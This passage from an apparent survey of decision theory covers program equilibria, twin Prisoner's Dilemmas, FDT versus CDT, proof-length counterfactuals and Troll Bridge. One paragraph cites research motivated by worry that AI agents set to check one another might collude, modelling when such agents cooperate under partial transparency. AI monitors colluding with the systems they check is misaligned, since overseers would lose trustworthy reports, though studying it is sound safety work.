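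They also correct a mistake about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". With a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent, but Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If DIMCID found a proof that it defects, the implication would follow vacuously, and DIMCID would defect. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that it defects. As in the five-and-ten problem, the program acts on a vacuous implication about an action it doesn't take.

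A similar program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC acts on this implication, it cooperates, which makes the "if" part true, so the implication isn't vacuous. No opponent can exploit CIMCIC, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

### Simulation with a small chance of cooperating outright

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) makes simulation work by adding a little randomness. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

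When two of these programs meet, each simulated program also has probability ε of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain has exactly n levels, counting the original program as the first, is (1 − ε)^(n − 1) × ε. The expected number of levels is 1/ε, so at ε = 0.05 it is 20, and the chain exceeds 100 levels with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chain ends with probability 1. Its last program cooperates and every earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate.

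An opponent can sometimes exploit Oesterheld's program. At ε = 0.05, the program gets an average of 0.95 against DefectBot, compared with FairBot's 1, and DefectBot gets 1.10. In general, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε against Oesterheld's program, which gets 2 against itself. A player facing Oesterheld's program therefore does better by submitting the same program than by submitting DefectBot, as long as ε is below one half. A smaller ε reduces the risk of exploitation but makes the chain longer. At ε = 0.01, the expected number of levels is 100.

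*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes simulation as more practical than proof search, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Programs that use the two methods can also cooperate with each other. If FairBot finds a proof that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. Löb's theorem therefore applies to this pair as well.

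With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, or 1.9 at ε = 0.05, so the number of simulations tends to grow instead of dying out. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random depth and then control the random numbers it passes to the programs it simulates, so that each of them draws a smaller depth. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave every player better off than the worst the others could force on her. Without a shared source, programs based on simulation can't reach some of the equilibria that Tennenholtz's exact-copy method allows.

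### Whether real agents can read each other's code

Barasz and colleagues concede that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial, and that even the bounded programs may take impractically long to run. They think people's ability to read one another resembles such an exchange only slightly. They claim to show only that this kind of cooperation is possible.

The assumption that players can read each other's code is more plausible for software. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be smart contracts, or prompts that people write and language models interpret. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines language models in such games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

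Critch and colleagues extend the idea to institutions, which can inspect each other's rules and staff. Suppose two companies each have a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. After an inspection, both sign a statement that they will cooperate. Each company reads the statement, concludes that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. The statement is circular, but it makes itself true if the policies are as described. By the same reasoning, companies that work together only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a betrayal may start to defect, as two CUPODs do, if they let each other inspect them.

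They also argue that ordinary game theory already assumes a good deal of transparency. To reach a Nash equilibrium, the players must somehow have come to correctly expect each other's strategies, and whatever gave them that knowledge could perhaps have revealed their commitments too. This reply is weak for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players can reach mutual defection without knowing anything about each other.

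Critch and colleagues suggest that partial knowledge may be enough for cooperation. Their probabilistic version of FairBot cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. With large budgets and q = 0.9, two of these programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time. But each program still reads the other's code perfectly, and only their moves are random.

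Duclaux and colleagues test partial knowledge more directly, because they worry that AI agents meant to check one another might collude. Their programs receive a signal about the opponent instead of its code. A program cooperates if the signal makes it likely enough that the opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency. In a set of eight programs, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the signal is informative enough. If programs require a probability of 80%, a signal based on the opponent's behaviour has to remove 48% of the uncertainty about which program it is. If they require 50%, the signal has to remove 14%, and if they require certainty, only full transparency is enough. These figures are for one small set of programs and depend on an assumption about the open question that also affects PrudentBot.

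Duclaux and colleagues also prove that a signal doesn't help if each player can replace her program with one that makes a different move but sends the other player the same signal. The only pure equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, one player might test the other's program on sample inputs, but a program that behaves well on those inputs could still defect in the real game. The objection about reading code therefore holds whenever players can hide a change in what their programs will do.

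## A Prisoner's Dilemma between similar but not identical reasoners

Programs that read each other's code can decide whether to cooperate based on what they read. People usually can't read each other's reasoning this way, but a player may still know that the other person thinks much as she does. Whether this gives her a reason to cooperate depends on what she thinks the other would have done if she had chosen differently.

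In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player is the agent's exact psychological copy. The two sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but each knows that they reason in the same way. The payoffs are again 3 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

A CDT agent holds her twin's move fixed and defects, as in the ordinary game, so both twins get 1. FDT and EDT agents treat the twin's move as changing with their own, so they compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate.

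Afterwards, the CDT agent will say that she would have got 0 if she had cooperated, while the FDT agent will say that she would have got 1 if she had defected. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the prediction.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the twins should defect, although he grants that twins who cooperate do better. He suggests that a designer who wants cooperation could build CDT agents who care about others. If each twin valued the other's payoff as much as her own, cooperating would raise the total payoff from 3 to 4 if the other cooperated, and from 2 to 3 if the other defected. This is a good way to get cooperation, but it changes what the twins want, so it doesn't tell us what two selfish twins should do.

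### How similar the players have to be

Now suppose that the players are only similar. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same move as the agent, and suppose that q is the same whichever move she makes. For an EDT agent, the two moves are worth:

- cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Cooperating is better only if 2q > 3 − 2q, that is, if q > 3/4. At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so the agent cooperates. At q = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8, so she defects.

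The threshold depends on the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels them T (the temptation to defect alone), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone). Cooperating is better if q(R − P) > (1 − q)(T − S). In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, T, R, P and S are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, so q must exceed 0.5005. On this calculation, even players who are barely similar should cooperate. They should not if the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, because q must then exceed 0.75.

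The agent needs to know how much the other player's probability of cooperating varies with her own move. If the other cooperates with probability a when she cooperates and b when she defects, cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 1 + 2b, so cooperating is better only if a − b is greater than 1/2. How often players match is easy to confuse with q, but it doesn't measure this difference. Suppose 95% of people cooperate and all decide independently. Two of them will make the same move 90.5% of the time, but a defector still meets a cooperator 95% of the time, so defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating.

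### "We are both rational, so they will choose what I choose"

One short argument for a q close to 1 is that we are both rational, so the other player will choose whatever I choose. The blog Technically Exists (2024) describes a version of this idea called superrationality. A superrational agent reasons mostly as a CDT agent does, but she also recognises that other superrational agents will reason as she does, so she cooperates with her twin.

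If only one move is rational, two rational players will both make it, but that move might be to defect. Two CDT agents can each be certain that the other will choose as she does, and still both defect. To conclude that rational players will cooperate, we also need the claim that the other player would have chosen differently if the agent had.

That claim can be false even if the players have the same goal. Suppose Ann and Ben both want as much money as possible. Ann thinks of Ben as someone like herself and works out what two such people should do. Ben thinks of Ann as a stranger, recalls how often strangers have cheated him, and defects. They choose their moves by different calculations, so Ben would defect whatever Ann concluded. Soares's stag hunters could rely on each other because the same short calculation determined both their choices.

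The players' choices can also differ if one player reasons further than the other. Suppose both have concluded that they will cooperate, and Ann then notices that she can get 3 by defecting. If Ben hasn't taken this extra step, he cooperates and gets 0. If he has, both defect. A player who is only similar to her opponent may hope that she alone took the extra step, but an exact twin can't gain this way because her copy takes every step she takes.

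Finally, players may match in their usual choices but not when one of them deviates. Suppose two machines run the same program, which cooperates, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a fault that reverses its move. They match 99.8% of the time. But when one defects, the other still cooperates 99.9% of the time, so anyone who relies on records of their past moves will conclude that defecting gives a higher payoff. Faults caused all of those defections, so the records don't show what would happen if the program itself returned "defect".

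*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2023) quotes Garrabrant's description of a learner that makes this mistake. An EDT agent that uses a logical inductor plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The agent starts by cooperating and occasionally defects at random. The opponent can't predict these random defections, so defecting gets the agent a better result, and it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too, but the agent still regards the opponent's move as independent of its own.

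### Two approximations of one theory

FDT is meant to separate accidental matches from dependable ones. It relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. The behaviour of two systems subjunctively depends on a function if both compute it. The term covers the logical dependence between two calculators, and Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case.

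The match doesn't have to be perfect, just as Newcomb's predictor doesn't. If a twin's move matches the output of the agent's function with probability q, an FDT agent can do the same calculation as the EDT agent and cooperate when q exceeds 3/4. It is less clear what an FDT agent should do when neither player is a noisy copy of the other. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that an FDT agent cooperates because the other player is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm".

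Sylvester Kollin argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) that the usual, causal form of FDT defects when the two players only closely approximate each other. This form fixes the output of the agent's procedure in a graph of logical facts and follows the arrows to see what else changes. Kollin distinguishes it from an evidential form, which conditions on the output as evidence.

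1. Real agents can't compute the ideal theory. They approximate it, for example by sampling possible outcomes or using rules of thumb.
2. Two agents will do this in different ways. They therefore compute different functions, which need separate nodes in the graph.
3. Arrows run from the ideal theory to both approximations, but not from one approximation to the other. Given what the ideal theory recommends, the two outputs are independent.
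4. An agent who uses the causal form changes only the output of her own approximation, so she holds the other player's move fixed.
5. Defecting then pays 1 more whatever the other player does, so both defect.

In the evidential form, the agent's output is evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and so about the other player's output. Suppose each approximation agrees with the ideal theory 90% of the time, and the agent thinks the theory is equally likely to recommend either move. The players then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is above 3/4, so the agent cooperates.

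Kollin adds the demanding condition that nothing else the agent knows makes this evidence redundant. Suppose she is already 90% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.89 if she cooperates and 0.50 if she defects. The difference is less than 1/2, so she defects. If she is certain of the recommendation, her own move gives her no evidence about the other player's, and she reasons like a CDT agent. In this model, the evidential form leads to cooperation only if the agent is quite unsure what her own ideal theory recommends in a famous problem.

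Kollin admits he has no strong argument that the arrows run from the ideal theory to its approximations. But the causal form defects as long as no path leads from one player's approximation to the other's. If the second player approximated the first instead of the ideal theory, there would be such a path, and both might cooperate. For the same reason, Kollin thinks the causal form would one-box if Omega modelled the agent's own approximation.

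The two players might also happen to use the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is too improbable to matter, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the connection between the players' moves. But how probable it has to be depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent should cooperate only if the probability is above 1/2. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the threshold is only 0.1%, because the agent gains $999,000 if both players switch from defecting to cooperating, but only $1,000 by defecting when the other player's move is fixed.

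Another objection is that both players may follow the ideal theory exactly in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it is so simple, even if they only approximate the theory in other problems. Kollin replies that they would also have to agree exactly on which problems to treat this way. He represents a theory as a table that lists an action for every situation, so two tables that differ in one entry are different theories. This reply seems too strict. If a few lines of reasoning settle the move, two agents can share those lines even if they disagree about other problems, much as Soares's Omicron shares only a small calculation with the person she predicts.

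But Yudkowsky and Soares's formula gives Kollin some support. The variable an FDT agent sets is the output of FDT for her particular model of the world. Players with different beliefs therefore have different variables, and the graph must show how one affects the other. A commenter on Kollin's post replies that logical nodes are practical tools for predicting what follows from a decision, and that an agent needn't derive them from the exact history of her software. She could then use one node for both players, but she would still need a reason to expect their moves to change together.

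Kollin also considers an agent who reasons as if she set the ideal theory's output, since the other player's approximation depends on it. Suppose both players reason this way and know that they both do. Each imagines that she is the ideal theory and that her opponent is an approximator. She expects the opponent to imagine a game between two ideal players and so to cooperate. Both therefore defect, each hoping to get 3. This is the extra step that Ann took against Ben. Kollin isn't sure how to formalise this kind of reasoning, or whether it is sound.

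He assumes that a reasonable theory should cooperate with a similar opponent, and concludes only that anyone who agrees should prefer the evidential form. He doesn't claim that the evidential form always succeeds, since agents with too little computing power may overlook the correlation, and agents that developed from different initial principles may not be similar enough.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

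Schwarz's objection applies even to exact twins. FDT relies on counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for evaluating them. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and he has three more specific worries.

When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked like this, anything would follow from the supposition that FDT recommends defecting, even that the twin both defects and cooperates.

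The agent's probabilities might also become incoherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while she makes the supposition, but basic arithmetic may imply that the supposition is false. She would then be certain of basic arithmetic and also certain that something it implies is false. Schwarz notes that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce to FDT, because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

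His third worry is that the supposition is too general, because it concerns a function that many agents may use at different times. It isn't clear what the agent should hold fixed. If she supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, she may also have to change its answers to others. FDT could then recommend an act in one problem because a different act would be useful in another.

Schwarz gives an example in which this generality seems harmful. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his position has no children and is happier. A commenter replied that FDT still does better because it makes its followers more likely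 to exist. Schwarz answered that he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the missing account as a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. They say that an FDT agent doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if her algorithm had a different output. People seem to answer such questions fairly well. Setting the general question aside is a reasonable way to start a research programme, but it means that FDT gives definite advice only when someone has already decided what depends on what. This is easy to decide for exact twins, but it is the point in dispute for Kollin's two approximations.

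Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor imagines something impossible, namely that the predictor makes a mistake. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. He says that when we suppose that an agent takes one box, we also suppose that her decision function returns "one-box". That avoids any conflict between her act and her function. But with an exact, deterministic twin, the same function produces both moves. To suppose that only one of them changes, we have to give the function two different outputs or suppose that the twins aren't exact copies. If the players are merely similar, we can suppose without contradiction that one cooperates and the other defects, so the objection no longer applies.

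### Whether capable agents share a decision procedure

Players would not have to worry about approximations if all sufficiently capable agents came to reason the same way. DiGiovanni examines this claim for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, as part of its work on conflict between advanced AI systems.

He is concerned with bargaining, which is harder than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can agree that they want mutual cooperation, and they can secure it with conditional programs. Bargainers may want different outcomes and commit to incompatible demands, as Kokotajlo's two agents do. If nearly all capable agents used the same decision procedure, each could expect its own fair demand to lead the others to make fair demands too.

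In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni defines a decision procedure as the process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice. Two agents may share an ideal decision theory and still have different procedures, because they may describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or approximate ideal reasoning in different ways. They may also have different evidence when they commit.

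These differences may persist even if competition favours the most effective procedures. DiGiovanni argues that agents may enter important negotiations long before they are as capable as they could be. How well a bargaining method works also depends on the other bargainers. A highly capable agent may learn to demand a lot if its opponents have mostly given in, or to compromise if they have been stubborn.

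He also doubts that competition favours FDT over CDT. A CDT agent can gain many of the same benefits by committing itself in advance whenever others will see the commitment and respond to it. An agent that expects its opponent to give in also has a reason to make its own choice independent of the opponent's, so some agents may try to avoid the similarity that would let them coordinate.

A defender might say that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by considering what it would do in their place. DiGiovanni quotes the economist David Pearce, who objected in 1984 that this argument assumes there is only one rational choice. DiGiovanni thinks rational agents more realistically fall into several clusters, and that an agent can accurately predict others from similarity alone only if they are in its own cluster.

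This allows cooperation within a cluster, because an agent that recognises another member can treat it much like a twin. If the agent can't tell whether the other player belongs to its cluster, and outsiders' moves don't depend on its own, then with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 it should cooperate only if the other player is more than 50% likely to belong.

DiGiovanni's argument shows that a shared procedure isn't guaranteed, but he doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable or rational. He thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to being confident of this on the grounds that they will all reason alike.

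## A proposal to read consequences off the shortest proof

FDT needs a rule for what follows when an agent supposes that its procedure returns something it doesn't, because in standard logic everything follows from a false supposition. In May 2015 Scott Garrabrant suggested choosing among these implications by comparing the lengths of their proofs. A vacuous implication usually needs a longer proof than a real one, since the proof has to show that the supposition is false. So if one implication has a much shorter proof than a conflicting one, it may be the real consequence.

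### The conjecture

Garrabrant made the conjecture at a MIRI workshop on decision theory. For two sentences φ and ψ, it reads:

If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

Most people at the workshop thought this couldn't be right. They started calling it the trolljecture after many failed attempts to find a good counterexample.

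The conjecture gives a sufficient condition rather than a definition, and Garrabrant kept it informal on purpose. "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" refers to a judgement that people seem able to make. For example, P would equal NP if the standard problem 3SAT were quick to solve, and this seems right whether or not P equals NP. "Much shorter" can mean half as long until someone has a reason to be more exact. Garrabrant also chose not to name a proof system. He didn't want to count it as a counterexample if PA has no proof of φ → ¬ψ but a stronger theory has a very short one, and that short proof is the reason we reject ψ.

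In the five-and-ten problem, let φ be A() = 10 and ψ be U() = 10. We can prove φ → ψ just by reading one line of U(), but to prove φ → ¬ψ we have to reason about the agent's search, either through Löb's theorem or by tracing the search to its end. The first proof is much shorter, so by the conjecture, taking the ten yields 10, even though PA proves both implications and the agent takes the five.

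The conjecture is harder to apply when U() runs a long calculation before it returns the ten, because the spurious proof can then be shorter than the genuine one. But a spurious proof makes the agent take the five, and PA can verify this with a somewhat longer proof. That longer proof refutes A() = 10, so both "taking the ten yields 0" and its rival follow immediately. If neither implication has a proof much shorter than the other's, the conjecture gives no answer, which is better than a wrong one. In general, the conjecture can decide between two implications only if one of them has a proof much shorter than any refutation of φ.

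People sometimes have an opinion about what would follow from a false statement even when its refutation is very short. A commenter on the conjecture gave the example of supposing that 52 × 63 is 3126, when it is 3276. This leads to a contradiction in a few steps, and so to a quick proof that some map needs five colours. It seems more sensible to conclude that 51 × 63 would be 3063, which is 63 less than 3126.

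### Short proofs and limited predictors

Another commenter connected the conjecture with Agent Simulates Predictor. An agent may be able to prove what its action would lead to but unable to find a proof of which action it will take. Similarly, a predictor with limited compute can predict the agent's choice only if there is a short enough proof about the agent, so proof length limits who can predict whom.

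For an agent to one-box for the right reason, a correct forecast has to be a consequence of its action. According to the conjecture, this calls for a short proof of

A() = 1 → the predictor forecasts 1.

The commenter pointed out that there isn't always such a proof. The agent has to reason in a way that the predictor can reason about.

When the predictor searches through proofs in PA, a lemma in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a short proof of the link between the agent's action and the prediction. Suppose ZFC has a proof, about log N in length, that the agent halts within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of about that length that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes. This proof can be short because it shows that PA could trace the agent's run, without tracing the run step by step. A proof of the agent's actual choice may need something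 like N steps. If the agent in fact two-boxes but only a long proof shows it, a full box is still the consequence of one-boxing under the conjecture.

This support disappears when the agent is too easy to predict. The agent in the original Agent Simulates Predictor program two-boxes because B + 1,000 is larger than B, and a very weak predictor can follow that argument. But the same short argument refutes A() = 1, so there are quick proofs both that one-boxing implies a full box and that it implies an empty one, and the conjecture gives no basis for choosing between them. The proposal is most needed where a short argument settles the choice, but such an argument also makes the alternatives easy to refute. The conjecture helps only if the link between choice and forecast is even easier to prove than the choice itself, as it is when the problem's program visibly calls the agent's code twice.

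The agent can also be predictable but unable to prove the consequences of its actions when the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC and the agent searches in PA. The predictor has a short proof that the agent two-boxes, but PA has no proof of any length that one-boxing brings the million.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat replied to Garrabrant's post with a counterexample he had found the day before. He then simplified it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Troll Bridge grew out of this problem:

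```
def U():
    if A() == 1 and PA is consistent: return 10
    if A() == 1: return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    return 2
```

Let φ be A() = 1 and ψ be U() = 0. To prove φ → ψ, let T be PA with the extra axiom "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0".

1. T proves that PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would bring 0.
2. T proves □(A() = 1 → U() = 10), because the agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds.
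3. T proves □(A() = 1), because PA can verify a successful search and read off what the agent does.
4. By lines 2 and 3, T proves □(U() = 10). If PA also proved A() = 1 → U() = 0, it would prove U() = 0 and be inconsistent. By line 1, T therefore proves that PA has no proof of A() = 1 → U() = 0.
5. "A() = 1 → U() = 0" is the negation of T's extra axiom. So T has proved that PA can't refute that axiom, which means that T is consistent.
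6. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is therefore inconsistent.
7. So PA refutes the extra axiom, which means that ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 0.

PA has no proof of the rival implication, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0. If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". In the resulting theory, the agent's search succeeds, the agent takes action 1, and it gets 0, so PA can't rule this out.

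Only one of the two implications has a proof, so the conjecture implies that action 1 would bring 0. By the same reasoning, PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Both conclusions look wrong, since PA is consistent and the code of U() therefore gives 10 for action 1. Eisenstat allows that someone might prefer to be unsure and give each payoff some probability, but he still finds it surprising that an account of counterfactuals should assign certainty to the less intuitive one.

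Eisenstat also gives a version in which both implications have proofs, by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The wrong implication then has a proof whose length grows only as log n. PA can also prove the correct one, A() = 1 → U() = 10, by tracing the failed search and concluding that the agent takes action 2, which makes the implication vacuously true. But this proof must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1. For large n, it is therefore much longer than the proof of the wrong implication.

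*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* mentions another counterexample, by Benja Fallenstein. An agent gets 5 for taking action 2. It gets 10 for taking action 1, unless PA proves that it won't take action 1, in which case it gets 0 for that action. A program that always takes action 1 gets 10. But PA proves that a proof-based agent would get 0 from action 1, so the proof-based agent takes action 2.

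Fallenstein explains the result through the models of PA, which are the structures that satisfy its axioms. The ordinary numbers are one model, but others also contain infinitely large "numbers", some of which can encode "proofs" that don't really exist. PA proves φ → ψ exactly when ψ is true in every model in which φ is true. The agent doesn't take action 1 in the ordinary numbers, so what PA proves about the consequences of action 1 depends only on the other models. In every model where the agent does take action 1, there is also a "proof" in PA that it doesn't, and so the payoff is 0. These aren't the models people have in mind when they ask what would have happened if the agent had taken action 1.

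### Whether the verdict is absurd only to us

Eisenstat considered a defence of the example's verdict when he first posted it. We assume that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, but PA can't prove this. Perhaps counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, so that action 1 would bring 10 for us but 0 for someone who reasons only in PA.

He doubted this for much the same reason Demski later gave about the bridge. PA proves a definite answer, whereas a lack of information would explain why it had no proof either way. This objection seems right.

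The defence does suggest a repair, adding the assumption that we make and PA doesn't. With that assumption, proving that action 1 brings 10 takes only a few steps, as in Troll Bridge. On a strict reading, then, Eisenstat's example is the kind Garrabrant wanted to exclude by not naming a proof system.

### A second version that assumes consistency

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* develops this repair. Let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from a set of axioms S. The post gives φ the value

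ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

and treats it as something like the probability that φ would be true if S were. In Eisenstat's problem, S consists of PA, the axiom that PA is consistent, and the supposition A() = 1. These axioms contradict one another, so both U() = 10 and its negation have proofs. If the first proof took 100 characters and the second 9,900, U() = 10 would have a value of 0.99. The second should indeed be much longer, because it has to include a proof of Gödel's theorem. The post proposes that in problems of this type, with strong enough consistency axioms, the correct counterfactuals are the ones with high values.

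If the shortest contradiction in S has length N, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2), so a short contradiction keeps all values away from 0 and 1. This may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because the theorem's proof is so long, but very little about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3. The early set theorists are a harder case. Russell's paradox showed that their axioms led to a contradiction in a few lines, but they had reasoned mostly coherently from those axioms because they hadn't noticed the contradiction.

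A reader asked how the new version would handle Agent Simulates Predictor. The tentative answer was that, supposing the agent one-boxes, a payoff of a million and a payoff of nothing would each have a value of about 1/2, which would leave the agent with no reason to one-box.

Eisenstat then found a counterexample to a slightly stronger version, which assumes that PA is sound as well as consistent. Let X be a claim unrelated to the agent that has no short proof or refutation, perhaps that some extremely distant digit of π is even. Action a brings 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, while action b brings 5. The agent takes a if PA has a short proof that a brings 10, and otherwise takes b. It finds no such proof, so it takes b.

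If the agent takes a, its search must have found a short proof that a brings 10. PA is sound, so a does bring 10. This argument is very short and works even if the digit is odd. The post now has a note that its version of the conjecture also fails.

One commenter at first saw nothing wrong with this verdict, because if the agent had taken a, its search must have succeeded. The commenter then saw that this reasoning goes backward from an action to the mathematics that produced it, the same step that had broken the original conjecture. But we can't forbid all such steps. If two programs have different code but check the same mathematical fact, we may have to reason from one program's action back to that fact to infer what the other does. So the commenter still considered proof length the best candidate.

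### Dependence on the proof system

Slepnev's objection that proof length depends on how the formal system is set up applies here too. Mathematicians change proof lengths whenever they start using a proved theorem as a premise. According to a comment on the second version, it is much easier to find the contradiction in the agent's getting 10 if Gödel's theorem is among the axioms. Including the theorem makes no new sentence provable, but it lowers the value of U() = 10. Adding a known theorem to the axioms shouldn't change what the agent would have got.

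*An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* (2015) tries to avoid this by not measuring proofs. It starts with the supposition φ and draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely. It keeps a sentence only if the sentence is true and consistent with everything kept so far. The probability of ψ is the chance that ψ eventually follows. Simple truths tend to come early, so the post hopes that a simple argument from φ to ψ will usually be complete before a sentence that conflicts with ψ is kept, but it presents this as an unverified intuition. The procedure also requires knowing which sentences of arithmetic are true, which no program can decide in general, though the post suggests using PA as a substitute. The procedure would still depend on the notation, since that determines which sentences are short.

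In Eisenstat's first problem, the result would depend on the order of the draws. If "PA is consistent" came early, the procedure would have to reject some later truth that conflicts with that statement and the supposition together. If enough of PA's axioms came first, the procedure would reject "PA is consistent" and conclude that action 1 brings 0.

Proof length remains a useful guide in cases like the simple five-and-ten problem, where the payoff can be read from the code and any refutation of the action is much longer. *Counterfactual Induction* later built a variant of logical induction around this idea. Eisenstat is pessimistic about turning it into a general theory. He agrees that easily proved facts often seem to come early, with many other facts depending on them. But it is easy to write a statement that is hard to evaluate and still doesn't depend on what the agent does, like the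 one about the digit of π.

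## Proposals to free expected consequences from proofs

An agent that compares proof lengths still infers an action's consequences from what a theory proves about it. Other proposals let the agent prove whatever it can, but change how its proofs affect its expectations. They all try to block the same step in the Troll Bridge argument, where the agent has proved that crossing is bad, so it expects crossing to be bad and doesn't cross.

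For an EDT agent, this step follows from the usual formula for conditional probability, which divides P(cross and U = −10) by P(cross). Suppose P(cross) is 0.2. Once the agent has proved cross → U = −10, it assigns no probability to a safe crossing, so all 0.2 is on crossings that end in an explosion. The ratio is 0.2/0.2, or 1, no matter how safe the agent thought the bridge was before the proof.

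Applying Löb's theorem depends on the same step. Let X be "crossing brings −10". To derive □X → X, we argue that an agent with a proof of X would cross only because of a fault, and that the troll would then blow up the bridge. If the agent could have the proof and still cross for a good reason, we can't derive □X → X, so Löb's theorem doesn't give the agent a proof of X.

### Counterfactuals as basic beliefs

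In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers an agent with a separate kind of belief, C(A|B), which means "if B happened, A would happen". The agent doesn't calculate C(A|B) from its other probabilities. Only one axiom has to hold:

C(A|B) and B → A.

By the axiom, if crossing would bring 10 and the agent crosses, it gets 10. The agent can therefore test a belief about an action by taking the action. If it doesn't take the action, the axiom doesn't constrain what would have happened. In particular, a proof of cross → U = −10 doesn't imply C(U = −10|cross).

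Demski credits the idea to Eisenstat but resisted it for a long time, because he wanted to know which logical counterfactuals were correct and doubted that anyone could say. Eisenstat thought this was the wrong question. The axioms of probability only rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs, for example by requiring that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and leave people to form their own beliefs about things like the weather. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise leave most counterfactuals to the agent and specify only the few constraints that separate rational sets of them from irrational ones.

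Demski calls the least restrictive version permissive CDT. ("CDT" here covers any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, including FDT.) The agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, without a chicken rule or random exploration. It may still experiment when the information seems valuable enough. It can avoid ever pressing a button that destroys the world, which an agent that explores at random would eventually press.

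Suppose this agent meets the troll that blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. The Löbian argument now goes as follows.

1. Suppose □(cross → U = −10).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its code, it had a higher counterfactual expectation for crossing than for staying.
3. In an EDT agent, line 1 would rule out such an expectation, so only a fault could explain the crossing. This agent can have the proof and still expect 10 from crossing.
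4. The crossing is therefore no sign that PA is inconsistent, and we can't conclude that U = −10.

So permissive CDT allows an agent to cross but doesn't require it. An agent that starts out believing crossing would bring −10 stays off the bridge and never tests the belief. Permissive CDT also allows two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and Demski thinks it allows too much.

### A sure loss for agents whose expectations differ

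His reason is that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones, a bookmaker can get her to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees she loses money.

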